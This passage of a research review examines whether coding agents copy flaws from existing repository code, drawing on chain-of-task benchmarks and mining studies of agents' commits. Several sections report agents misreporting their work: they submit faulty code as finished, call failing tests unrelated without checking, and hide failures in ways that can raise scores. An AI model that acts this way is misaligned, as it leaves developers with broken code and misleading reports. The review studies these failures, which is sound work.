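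The sentence is useful when the file is out of date, but it could be harmful when the file is right and the code is bad, because it tells the agent to prefer the bad code. For example, a team that writes "never build SQL queries by joining strings" in its instruction file, while old handlers still do so, needs agents to obey the file. Xu and Wu didn't test this case, but their sentence resembles the style instruction that widened the context-security gap in Sun and colleagues' study. It might be safer to instruct the agent to report the conflict and let a person decide, at least for choices that affect security or data.

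### When agents don't follow the code

Existing code had weaker effects in other experiments. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested agents on code that used good conventions but had no written standard. The agents chose the better form only 33% of the time, compared with 100% when they had a correct standard and 0% when the standard asked for the worse form. The researchers conclude that an out-of-date standard is worse than none.

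The 33% is far below the 96% that Zhu and colleagues found with unanimous local precedent. Zhu's prompts included an instruction to follow existing conventions, which may account for part of the difference. In the experiment that produced the 33%, each run also consisted of 12 tasks in a row, so an agent that ignored the good code at first would soon have had its own handlers as precedent. That experiment had no bare repository for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 33% came from the existing code and how much was the agents' default.

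In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 121 tasks in six Python projects. With no extra guidance, the models met 43% to 52% of the project norms that the task description left out. Many of these norms required things like updating the changelog, which a model can't learn to do by copying a neighbouring function. The models met 88% to 96% of the norms about how the code should behave.

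In one failure, DeepSeek V4 Flash omitted error handling from code it added to tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. One of the library's functions catches the error caused by certain malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again. When the model added a mode that processes text in chunks, it kept this recovery code in the old path but left it out of the new one. The new path still passed all 18 functional checks.

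In the 404 experiment, every new handler had to deal with a missing task somehow, so the agent only chose how. The chunking feature, by contrast, seemed complete without the recovery code. An agent may reliably copy how a project does something that the task requires and still miss a precaution that the task doesn't mention. If so, good error handling would be harder to pass on than a naming style. A single example can't establish this, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol did copy the bounds check in OpenSC when the similar code had one.

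### Clean and messy repositories

If agents copy poor idioms, a messy repository should lead to messy new code. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) used a setup that seems well suited to testing this, but they measured other outcomes. They made six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in how many rules of the code checker SonarQube they break. They had agents create these pairs by degrading clean code, for example by duplicating logic and adding dead code, or by cleaning up messy code.

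Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did each of 33 tasks ten times in a cleaner repository and ten times in a messier one, for 660 runs. The pass rate was practically the same, at 91.3% in the cleaner repositories and 92.1% in the messier ones. In the cleaner repositories, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The token saving is an average over tasks with very different results. If six control tasks are excluded, the agent read fewer tokens in the cleaner repository on 16 tasks and more on 11. Splitting a large function into named helpers made the right place easier to find in some tasks, but in others it gave the agent more code to read.

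Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so the company benefits from evidence that clean code saves money. They also chose the repositories, including three of the company's own private ones, and designed the tasks. They disclose these limits, and a higher pass rate on clean code would have served the company better than the unchanged rate they report.

Trivedi and Schmitt did not run SonarQube on the code that the agent wrote, so, as they acknowledge, their study can't show whether messy code leads to more messy code. The hidden tests would miss this kind of copying because they check only the application's external behaviour. If the researchers kept the finished code from the 660 runs, scanning it could provide a first answer.

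### From harmless idioms to flaws

The main weakness of the evidence from Zhu and colleagues is that their idioms are harmless, so an agent has no reason to avoid them. An agent that recognizes that existing code hides failures does have a reason to depart from it, so the 96% adoption rate does not estimate how often agents copy flaws.

Agents probably copy flaws to some extent too, since Sun and colleagues found an average gap of 35.4 points between secure and insecure C and C++ projects. That gap is smaller than the near-total shift with harmless idioms. This may be because agents partly resist bad examples, or only because the studies used different tasks, prompts and scores.

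Xu and Wu's results weakly suggest that the consequences of a choice affect what the agent does. Claude Code followed the outdated file in 14 of 16 kinds of choice, and one of the two exceptions was how to store money. Mixing whole cents with floating-point amounts can produce wrong totals, so the agent may have had a practical reason to follow the code instead.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants suppressed errors or unnecessary mocks in a repository and measures whether agents copy them. The closest evidence on errors is the choice between direct and central 404 responses, but both forms report the failure instead of suppressing it. The closest evidence on mocks is Hora and Robbes's count of commits, which can't show whether agents copy them. Hora and Robbes leave for future work whether the agents could have avoided some of these mocks, and whether the mocks are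 harmful.

Such experiments would be fairly simple to build from the task manager. To test for suppressed errors, researchers could make two copies of the repository, one with handlers that catch a database failure and return an empty list, and another with handlers that report it. After the agent adds its own handler, they would disconnect the database and see what the new code does. To test for mocks, they could vary how the existing tests use them, ask the agent for a feature with tests, and then break the real component to see whether the new tests fail.

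Both experiments would also need a bare repository, because agents may already suppress errors or add mocks by default.

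## Chains of tasks: what later agents do with earlier mistakes

In most of the agent experiments so far, the agent did a single task on code that the researchers supplied. In a chain of tasks, each request starts from the code that the previous one left, so the agent's own mistakes become part of the existing code. After each request, the researchers run tests to check that the new feature works and that earlier features still do. The agent doesn't see the tests or their results, so a mistake stays in the repository unless the agent finds it on its own.

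In the three main studies, the same agent works through a whole chain. Two of the studies start a fresh session for every request, so only the repository carries over from one request to the next. The third keeps one session open throughout.

### Separating the causes of a later failure

The success rate along a chain can fall even if early mistakes don't cause later ones. If an agent gets 95% of requests right and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Later requests may also be harder.

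The paired runs described in the background section avoid both problems. They compare an agent's results on its own code with its results on the developers' code, and then compare starting points that fail earlier tests with those that pass.

Neither comparison shows how often the agent copied a flaw. Suppose the web service's orders page is unsafe after an agent has worked in a repository with a faulty `lookup`. If repairing `lookup` made the page safe, the page had only relied on the faulty function; otherwise, the new code has a flaw of its own. Dinh and colleagues ran a similar test on completion models by attaching the new code to a correct beginning. None of the three chain studies included such a test, so their figures measure inheriting, including an unknown share of cases in which the agent also copied the flaw.

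### The same task from two histories

Pan and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, from 100 sequences of three changes in 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, worked through the sequences, producing 1,996 later tasks with a run from each history. The developers' changes keep the earlier tests passing, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete, so if any other earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible.

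Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own changes, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, so chance affects the result for each combination. The first task in each sequence starts from identical code in both settings, so the difference there, 1.8 points in the opposite direction, gives an idea of how large the effect of chance is.

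When earlier tests also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Part of this drop comes from how success is defined, since an existing failure that the agent doesn't fix counts against it even if its new work is perfect. The table shows the percentage-point change in success compared with the developers' code.

| The agent's starting code | Later tasks | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
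|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| All starting points | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |

Broken starting points account for about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss when weighted by the number of tasks. When the starting code passed the earlier tests, both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that an earlier change had already solved or that they couldn't check. The agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code on the stricter score, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

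The tasks in the second row are easier than those in the first. When agents started from the developers' code, they met the stricter standard on 54.3% of the tasks in the second row and 23.7% of those in the first. Agents that get their early changes right are more often working on easy sequences. The comparison within each row is still fair because both settings use the same tasks, but the reassuring result comes mostly from easier tasks.

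In 28% of the broken starting points, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next agent had no new code from that task to copy. In another 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly. In 26%, names were missing or functions took different arguments, which may just mean that the agent chose a different interface from the one the developers' tests expect. In the starting points that only behaved incorrectly, the loss on the new task was still 4.4 points.

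The researchers also checked whether the size or complexity of an agent's change, or its distance from the files the developers had edited, predicted trouble on the next task. None of these did, but the analysis had only 36 cases in which working agent code seemed to hurt the next task. This agrees with the SonarSource experiment, where the pass rate barely changed in messier repositories.

### A repeated line and a missing name

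The python-unidiff case from the background section shows copying and inheriting in the same few lines. The library reads diffs, which are text listings of the changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to add a helper that reads a diff from a string. The next was to let the class's constructor accept a string directly. Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote this (simplified):

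```python
# First task: the new helper
@classmethod
def from_string(cls, diff):
    return cls(diff.splitlines())

# Next task: the constructor accepts strings too
def __init__(self, f):
    if isinstance(f, str):
        f = f.splitlines()
    ...
```

Python's `splitlines` splits text into lines and discards the line breaks, whereas reading lines from an open file keeps them. The developers wrapped the string in `StringIO`, which makes a string behave like an open file, and their helper passed the hidden tests that the agent's helper failed.

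Starting from the developers' helper, the agent used `StringIO` in the constructor too. Starting from its own, it reused `splitlines` and failed.

`from_string` calls the constructor, not the reverse, so the faulty helper could not have broken the constructor. The new fault is a copy of the old one, which the agent also left unfixed in the helper. The agent may also use `splitlines` by default, since it chose it for the first task without its own helper as an example. If so, the developers' code steered the agent away from this habit, while the agent's own code reinforced it. But with one run per setting, the different outcome could also be chance.

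In another project, parse-crontab, the agent inherited a problem without copying anything. The task was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined the name for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later changes from the project's history brought in code that used `xrange`, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because the name was undefined.

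This case shows that code can pass the earlier tests and still be a faulty base for later work. The case also depends on the experiment's design, because the project's programmers wrote the later lines for a version in which the name existed. If they had been working on the agent's version, they would probably have noticed the missing name the first time they ran their code.

### Twenty requests in a row

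Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested much longer chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and ran ten models on each chain eight times. A chain was complete if the final repository passed every hidden test. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. They completed 95% of requests when they did them one at a time.

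The gap between 95% and 51% is less alarming than it looks, because unrelated mistakes would lower the completion rate to 36% by the earlier arithmetic. The actual rate is higher partly because it doesn't count mistakes that the agent later repaired. On a stricter score, which required every request to succeed at its own step without breaking anything, agents completed just under 40% of chains. A constant rate of first mistakes predicts this score to within three points for every model. A chain fails the stricter score at its first mistake, so the score can't measure how that mistake affects later requests.

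To measure that effect, Cuadron and Gupta started from points where an agent had submitted faulty work as finished. They had the agent continue with the next request and counted only failures of that request's own tests. For three models, they also ran the same requests starting from the developers' code. The table shows how often the next request failed.

| Model | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed mistake | The requests that followed a mistake, run from developers' code |
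|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Comparing the first two columns exaggerates the harm, since the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. The agents failed 1.7, 2.1 and 4.5 times as often on broken code as on the developers' code. The 8.7-point difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. The paper's summary says that requests on broken code fail about twice as often. That figure comes from the chains as they ran and doesn't control for difficulty, but it is a reasonable rough estimate.

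The harm extended to requests that didn't touch the code from the failed request. For these, the difference from the developers' code was still 14 to 26 points, with wide margins of error. An agent can call a faulty function without editing it, or use it as an example, and the study doesn't distinguish the two.

The conversation might also have misled the agents, because it still contained their own account of the faulty work. The researchers checked this by starting a new conversation on the same broken repository. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed about the same, and Claude Fable 5 did slightly worse. The harm therefore comes mainly from the repository, so ending a session doesn't remove it.

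*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop after a mistake. The study followed 73 features through 2 to 10 stages of development in four programming languages, with ten agents that each kept one session open. Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one.

This study has no runs that start from the developers' code, so some of the difference is due to harder features. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the figures were 72.6% and 29.0%. This comparison controls for difficulty but not ability, because the agents that passed the earlier stage may just be better. The features were also chosen so that every stage extends the one before. By contrast, only 29% of requests in the 20-request chains used something introduced by the request just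 before, so a mistake there had fewer chances to affect the next request.

Wang and colleagues also had three models read the records of each run. The models attributed 72.9% of failed later stages to defects from earlier stages by majority vote, 47.1% wholly and 25.9% partly. One of the researchers independently judged 90 stages and agreed with the vote every time. The label covers any failure that an earlier defect caused, so it doesn't show whether the agent repeated the defect or only relied on it. One judge, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the tested agents, and it is made by Tencent, where several of the researchers work. The majority vote limits any one judge's influence, but a check by someone outside the team would be more convincing.

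### When agents disregard existing code

In 44% of first failures in the 20-request chains, the agent broke existing behaviour. In 85% of these cases, the damage included a feature from an earlier request in the same chain.

One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. The first task was to add three decorators, which are markers placed above a function. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. The next task was to let all three work together on one function. In a new session, the agent searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve and found that the decorators dated from the latest commit. It concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. The combined form worked, but a decorator used alone no longer registered anything.

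That latest commit was the agent's own answer to the previous request. The agent had the right concern and looked in the right place, but it treated new code as if nobody depended on it yet. An agent that copied the old behaviour without thinking would have done better here. The two tests that this agent broke stayed broken to the end of the chain.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of breakage much less often. Among runs whose finished feature worked, only 3.3% had broken other existing behaviour. Their agents kept the earlier stages in the same session, most of their chains were short, and the percentage excludes runs in which the feature failed. The two results are therefore compatible, and losing the earlier conversation may explain part of the difference. The cleo agent would probably not have dismissed its own decorators if the request for them had still been in its context.

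### Why the mistakes stay

Once a mistake is in the repository, agents rarely remove it. Pan and colleagues found that only 1.9% of tasks that started from broken code ended with every test passing. In the 20-request chains, 27% of the tests that failed at some point passed again later. According to the judges in Wang and colleagues' study, agents missed an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so noticing errors seems to be a bigger obstacle than repairing them.

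Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions in the 20-request chains, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was correct. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request is likely to write tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

Broken code makes an agent's own tests even less informative. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent's tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests of new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time. If the agent had failed the previous stage, that rate was 24.5%.

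Failing tests didn't help much either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but it did so in only 23 of those cases.

### Asking another agent to review the work

A team might ask a second agent to review each change before the next request builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with pairs of finished implementations in which the same model had answered the same request once correctly and once incorrectly. The reviewer saw one implementation at a time, didn't know who wrote it, and could write and run its own tests. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations.

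The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect implementations. The three GPT models rejected more of the incorrect ones, but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the incorrect one in only 19% of pairs.

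Sun and colleagues asked agents only about vulnerable code, so the earlier vulnerability figures don't show how often agents would also flag sound code. Here, GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the incorrect implementations and 58% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The vulnerability study did require agents to name the actual flaw, which makes it harder to score well by suspecting everything.

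The review task was unusually hard. Every incorrect implementation had got past the agent that wrote it, usually after a round of tests, so obvious mistakes were scarce. Some may not have been real mistakes, since a model judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests in the main experiment to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. A reviewer who has only the request cannot know about such requirements. The 53% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well agents review ordinary changes, but it shows that one agent's approval is weak evidence after another agent has tested the work.

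Some models were worse at catching their own mistakes than those of other models. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own incorrect implementations, but 37% to 52% of those written by other models. They may be more likely to accept an interpretation of a request that they produced themselves.

### What one outside message achieves

Agents did better when they learned that something was wrong. In another version of the 20-request chains, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent whenever any request but the last failed verification, without giving details. The agent then had one attempt at a repair, in a new session, before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points, and for seven of the ten the gain was larger than chance would explain.

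For every model, the repairs raised the share of chains in which something that had worked broke at some point. The increases ranged from 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent that starts a repair in a new session has to work out again how the code fits together and may damage something else while searching for the fault.

When a repair succeeded, the harm to later requests seems to have disappeared. In runs that continued the original conversation, five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes after one message. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, no worse than after a request that had been handled correctly from the start. After an unsuccessful repair, it failed 23% to 31% of the time. The mistakes that agents repaired were probably the easier ones, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of repair.

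Giving the models details helped more than repeating the message. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests raised the share of mistakes repaired in one attempt from about 30% to about 46%. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to reach the same share, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. An agent that believes it has understood the request can keep refining the wrong solution, but it can use the name of a failing test to decide where to look.

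Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions from GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, completion fell by at most two points compared with an error-free checker. Across all the false-alarm rates they tested, the code still worked after the unnecessary repair in about 98% of cases. But rejecting half of all correct submissions cancelled most of the checker's benefit.

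The hidden tests determined when to send the message, so the results show what a nearly ideal checker could achieve. A person who tries the feature after each request might catch the same mistakes if they are visible in use. Automated tests can also help. When the repository included the tests for earlier requests, and the models could run them, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean results. Those tests may have helped by exposing damage and by showing the names that later tests would require.

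### Working agent code as a base

Despite the problems described so far, models did almost as well building on agents' code as on developers' code in one direct comparison. Cuadron and Gupta had models answer a series of requests, retrying each until it passed the hidden tests, and then gave them one more request. They also ran that last request on the developers' code. Across 11 models, success on the agent's code was only 1 point lower on average, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 higher. Only three models showed a loss that chance would not easily explain.

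This result and that of Pan and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that agents' code deteriorates simply because agents keep building on it. Both groups tested many models or systems on real project histories and found little or no loss once the earlier work had passed its tests.

The comparison leaves out many of the harder projects, because 40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model, never produced a stretch of agent code that passed all the tests. It also relied on retrying until the tests passed, which an unattended agent can't do. And chains of 3 or 20 requests are short compared with years of work on a product, where awkward design might have more time to cause problems.

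### Flaws that the hidden tests don't detect

In all these results, "working" code means code that passes the hidden tests. The projects' developers wrote most of those tests to check features, so the tests would miss most of the flaws this reference covers.

In the web service example, the first handler joins strings to build its query, and an agent adds 19 more handlers that do the same. Each handler returns the right result when the hidden tests request an ordinary record, so the chain counts as complete even though it contains 20 SQL injection flaws. If Pan and colleagues or Cuadron and Gupta had such a repository in their data, it would be in the group where agent code does no harm. An agent might even find it especially easy to extend, because every handler has the same pattern to copy.

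Tests miss suppressed errors in a similar way. A test detects one only if it causes a failure and checks that the code reports it. A test of the orders page with a working database never runs the code that returns an empty list when the database is down. Suppressing errors could even raise a score, since code that continues after an error may pass a test it would have failed by crashing.

Copied mocks are hard to detect with the hidden tests, which grade the application and not the quality of the agent's own tests. An agent could copy a bad mock into every new test file without losing a point, unless the mock hid a fault that the hidden tests caught. Mocks might be one reason why agents' passing tests are such a poor guide to the hidden results, but none of the three studies counted mocks.

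Poor idioms are slightly more likely to show up, because they could make later requests harder. The paired comparisons found no such effect in working code, but they covered only the next few requests and didn't measure whether the idiom spread. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that their tests don't measure readability or readiness for production.

The chain studies therefore give strong evidence only about mistakes that a test can catch. A copied vulnerability usually leaves the next feature working, so it can persist because no test fails. A "failed" message doesn't help with it either, unless whoever sends the message also checks for security.

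## Evidence from real repositories and development teams

Researchers can search the code that agents add to public repositories for flaws the chain studies' tests would miss. These searches cover real work on thousands of projects, but they aren't controlled experiments. Developers choose which projects and tasks to give to agents, and the public record doesn't show what an agent had in its context when it wrote a line.

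### Mocks in agents' commits

Hora and Robbes found that coding agents' test commits add mocks more often than other test commits do. This comparison depends on identifying the agents' commits correctly. From 114,098 active GitHub repositories, the researchers kept 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects with configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. A team can add such a file and never use the agent, so they also searched the author and co-author lines of about 1.25 million commits from 2025 for agents' names. The search found 48,563 agent commits, and a manual check of 500 found no errors. The check covered only commits already attributed to agents, so it could not detect any that the search had missed.

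A commit counts as adding a mock if the new lines in its test files contain a name that includes a word such as `mock`, `stub` or `fake`, and the deleted lines don't contain the same name. Of 100 flagged commits that the researchers inspected, 94 did add mocks. But the count doesn't depend on what the project's tests looked like before, so an agent that imitates the mocks in the next file is counted the same way as one that adds the project's first mock.

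Agents may also do a different kind of testing work. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) from 391 Java repositories. Among pull requests of the same size in the same repository, those involving an agent added tests more often than the others, but modified and deleted existing tests less often. A new test probably needs a new mock more often than a correction to an old test does. If agents in Python and JavaScript projects work the same way, this alone would raise their rate of adding mocks.

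The gap in mocks also depends on which repositories are included. The second row of this table comes from dividing counts that Hora and Robbes report.

| Repositories | Agents' test commits that add mocks | Other test commits that add mocks |
|---|---|---|
| All, pooled | 36% | 26% |
| Created in 2025, pooled | 34% | 29% |
| At least 50 agent commits, median repository | 36% | 28% |
| 10 to 49 agent commits, median repository | 27% | 24% |

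In the last two rows, the researchers compared agents with other contributors to the same repository. They rate the difference as small in the repositories where agents are most active and negligible in the last row, where the median repository has only five agent commits that change tests. So part of the ten-point gap in the first row probably comes from agents working more in projects where everyone uses mocks.

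In the repositories with the most agent activity, agents add mocks to tests more often than human developers do. Agents that followed the existing tests exactly would add them about as often, so copying people's tests can't fully explain the difference. Agents may also be copying tests that earlier agents wrote.

Hora and Robbes also found that agents used less varied mocks than other contributors. Of the repositories where agents had added mocks, 32% had at least one agent commit with a fake and 33% had one with a spy, compared with 57% and 51% for other contributors. Agents may favor certain kinds of mock regardless of what the repository uses. But other contributors usually made more commits, so they had more chances to use each kind at least once.

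Written instructions may explain some of the differences between projects. Home Assistant, a home automation system, tells agents to mock external services, and 61 of its 87 agent test commits added mocks. Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, tells them "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks there, three of which concerned the language model. These are two selected cases, and human developers on Home Assistant may mock external services just as often. Still, the cases fit the experiments in which written rules outweighed existing code. Most projects have no such rule. In October 2025, only about 13,000 of the 112,000 `CLAUDE.md` files on GitHub mentioned mocks.

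### Swallowed exceptions

*AIRA* proposes a reason why models might suppress errors by default. People who rate a model's answers may penalize a program that crashes more than one that returns a poor result, so training on their ratings could teach a model to hide failures. William Parris, who devised the audit, used an automatic scanner to compare 955 files from agents' pull requests with 955 files that showed no sign of AI use. He matched the two groups by language and file size. The scanner reported 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, and the largest gap was in exception handling:

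| What the check looks for | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks that weaken guarantees | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "nothing found" and "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Background tasks without supervision | 80 | 96 |

So the AI files did not hide failures more often in every way the scanner can detect. *AIRA*'s result concerns code that catches an error after it occurs, whereas a silent fallback can prevent the error from occurring at all. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) treats the two as separate categories when it compares agents' code with people's. In the orders handler, for example, `request.args.get("ref", "")` would turn a missing reference number into an empty one, and the handler would search for an order that cannot exist instead of rejecting the request. A check for swallowed exceptions would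 miss this because no exception is raised.

The comparison is suggestive but not strong. The AI files came from 135 repositories and the human files from 279, so the difference may come from the projects rather than from who wrote the code. An agent's pull request can also edit a file that people wrote, so some of the handlers may be older than the agent's change. Parris both proposed the hypothesis and built the scanner.

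The figures also depend on which files were sampled. In a pilot with 300 files per group, serious problems were about equally common in Python code, at 0.11 per AI file and 0.12 per human file. In the larger comparison, the rates were 0.293 for AI files and 0.129 for human files. The human rate barely changed, so the new difference comes almost entirely from a different sample of AI files. In the pilot's human TypeScript group, a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious problems. The larger comparison found a difference in the same direction in all three languages, so the direction is more credible than the exact ratio.

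*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories, using automatic code checkers on the changed files before and after each commit. To exclude problems in older code, it counted only new problems on lines that the commit had changed. The most common was broad exception handling, in which one handler catches nearly every kind of error. All 41,374 cases were in Python, where they made up 14.9% of the problems.

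One case comes from ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code added these lines:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, `pass` discards the error and the program continues without the data. A commit fixed this within hours.

A broad handler may log the error before it continues, so the count of 41,374 overstates how often errors are silently suppressed. The measurement is fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported problems of all kinds and found that about 86% were real. The study shows that AI assistants often add broad handlers, but it has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that they do so more than people. It also doesn't show that the assistants copied the handlers.

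Many of the problems stay in the code long enough to serve as examples for later code. Across all kinds of problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository, and the share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old. Liu and colleagues don't report this figure for exception handlers alone.

Neither study recorded how the surrounding code handled errors, so their results fit a default habit at least as well as copying.

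### Duplicated functions and insecure patterns

A flaw can be duplicated even when no text is repeated. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the new functions in a pull request resembled functions already in the repository. It used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar numbers even if their wording differs. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, and scores averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

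These scores come from 617 pull requests in a single repository, crewAI, and they don't measure the percentage of duplicated code. A pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match than one with few, and the scores don't correct for that.

A high score doesn't show that an agent copied a flaw, because the score can be high whether or not the agent read the original code. In the web service, an agent that never opened `lookup` might write its own version. The new function would then reflect the agent's default, which could well be a parameterized query. An agent that read `lookup` and rewrote it under another name might have copied the joined string too.

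Agents seem to overlook a lot of existing code. In the benchmark for *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents read 83.6% of the relevant repository code on the first turn of a project but only 35.4% on the fifth. Some duplication is therefore a sign that an agent overlooked existing code rather than copied it. Duplication still makes flaws harder to remove, because a developer who fixes one version can miss the other.

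Huang, Jaisri and colleagues suspect that reviewers miss such duplicates, because review comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust than comments on people's. But tone is a poor measure of what a reviewer noticed, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone had pointed out the duplicates.

Agents compare more favorably with people on insecure patterns. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns associated with eight vulnerability classes, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents less often wrote passwords or keys into the code or used commands that run text as code, but there was no clear difference in how often they built SQL queries by joining strings.

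Claude Code was an exception, with a rate of 9.5%. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and longer changes have more room for suspicious patterns. When Kraishan counted patterns per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents that are now more than a year old.

Kraishan's result is compatible with copying, because agents that copy would write safe code in projects where the existing code is safe. Secure examples did help agents in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Finding repeated flaws would require comparing each insecure line with the code already in the repository, but Kraishan searched only the added lines.

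*AIRA*, *More Code, Less Reuse* and Kraishan's study all take their agent code from *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, so the three studies are not independent. If the collection overrepresents certain agents or projects, that could bias all three results.

Liu and colleagues describe a flaw much like the joined query in the web service. In Data Formulator, a Microsoft tool, Copilot added a handler that put a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query. The code stayed in the repository for several weeks. Any agent that opened the file during that time would have had the query in its context, but the researchers didn't check whether later code repeated it.

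### How repository data could isolate copying

Most of these studies compare agents with people. Even a perfect comparison of that kind would not measure copying, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose two projects contain exception handlers by both people and agents, and a researcher counts how many of the handlers suppress errors:

| | People's handlers that suppress errors | Agents' handlers that suppress errors |
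|---|---|---|
| Project A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Project B | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Both projects | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Agents suppress errors almost four times as often as people across the two projects combined, but exactly as often as people within each project. The overall gap exists only because the agents did most of their work in project A, where both agents and people suppress errors more often.

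Agents that copied local practice perfectly would produce these figures, yet comparing them with people in the same project shows no difference. The gap between the agents' rates in the two projects, 60% in one and 10% in the other, may be a sign of copying. But it could also arise because Project A is a program that has to keep running whatever happens, or because its instruction file asks for broad handlers.

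A better analysis would ask whether the code near an agent's change, as it stood just before the change, predicts what the agent wrote. For exception handlers, a researcher could fit this model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × s + c × x

P is the probability that an agent's new handler suppresses errors, and s is the share of nearby handlers that already did so. The term x stands for other influences, such as the size of the change and the agent's model, and c is the strength of their effect. Each repository has its own baseline, a, which accounts for lasting differences between projects. If b is positive, agents suppress errors more often where the nearby code already did, even within one repository.

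Milanese and colleagues also used models that give each repository its own baseline, but they compared agents with people. These baselines can change the result considerably. Across all repositories, 60.1% of pull requests involving an agent changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. Among changes of equal size within a repository, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part.

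A positive b would still not prove copying, because neighbouring parts of a program may need to handle errors in the same way. Clean-ups offer a better test. If agents copy what they read, and a team replaces the handlers that suppress errors in one module but not in another, the handlers that agents write later should improve more in the first module. The researcher would have to exclude clean-ups in which the team also changed its instructions to agents. Running the same analysis on code written by people on the team would show whether agents follow nearby code more closely than people do.

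No published study appears to have done this. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) recommends following repositories over time and lists the effect of a repository's code quality on agents as a subject for future research. The closest work is by He and colleagues (2026, a different paper from the one on repository norms). According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, projects that adopted Cursor had a lasting increase in complexity and in warnings from code checkers, compared with similar projects. The result concerns whole projects, so it can't show whether the new warnings were of the same kind as the old ones.

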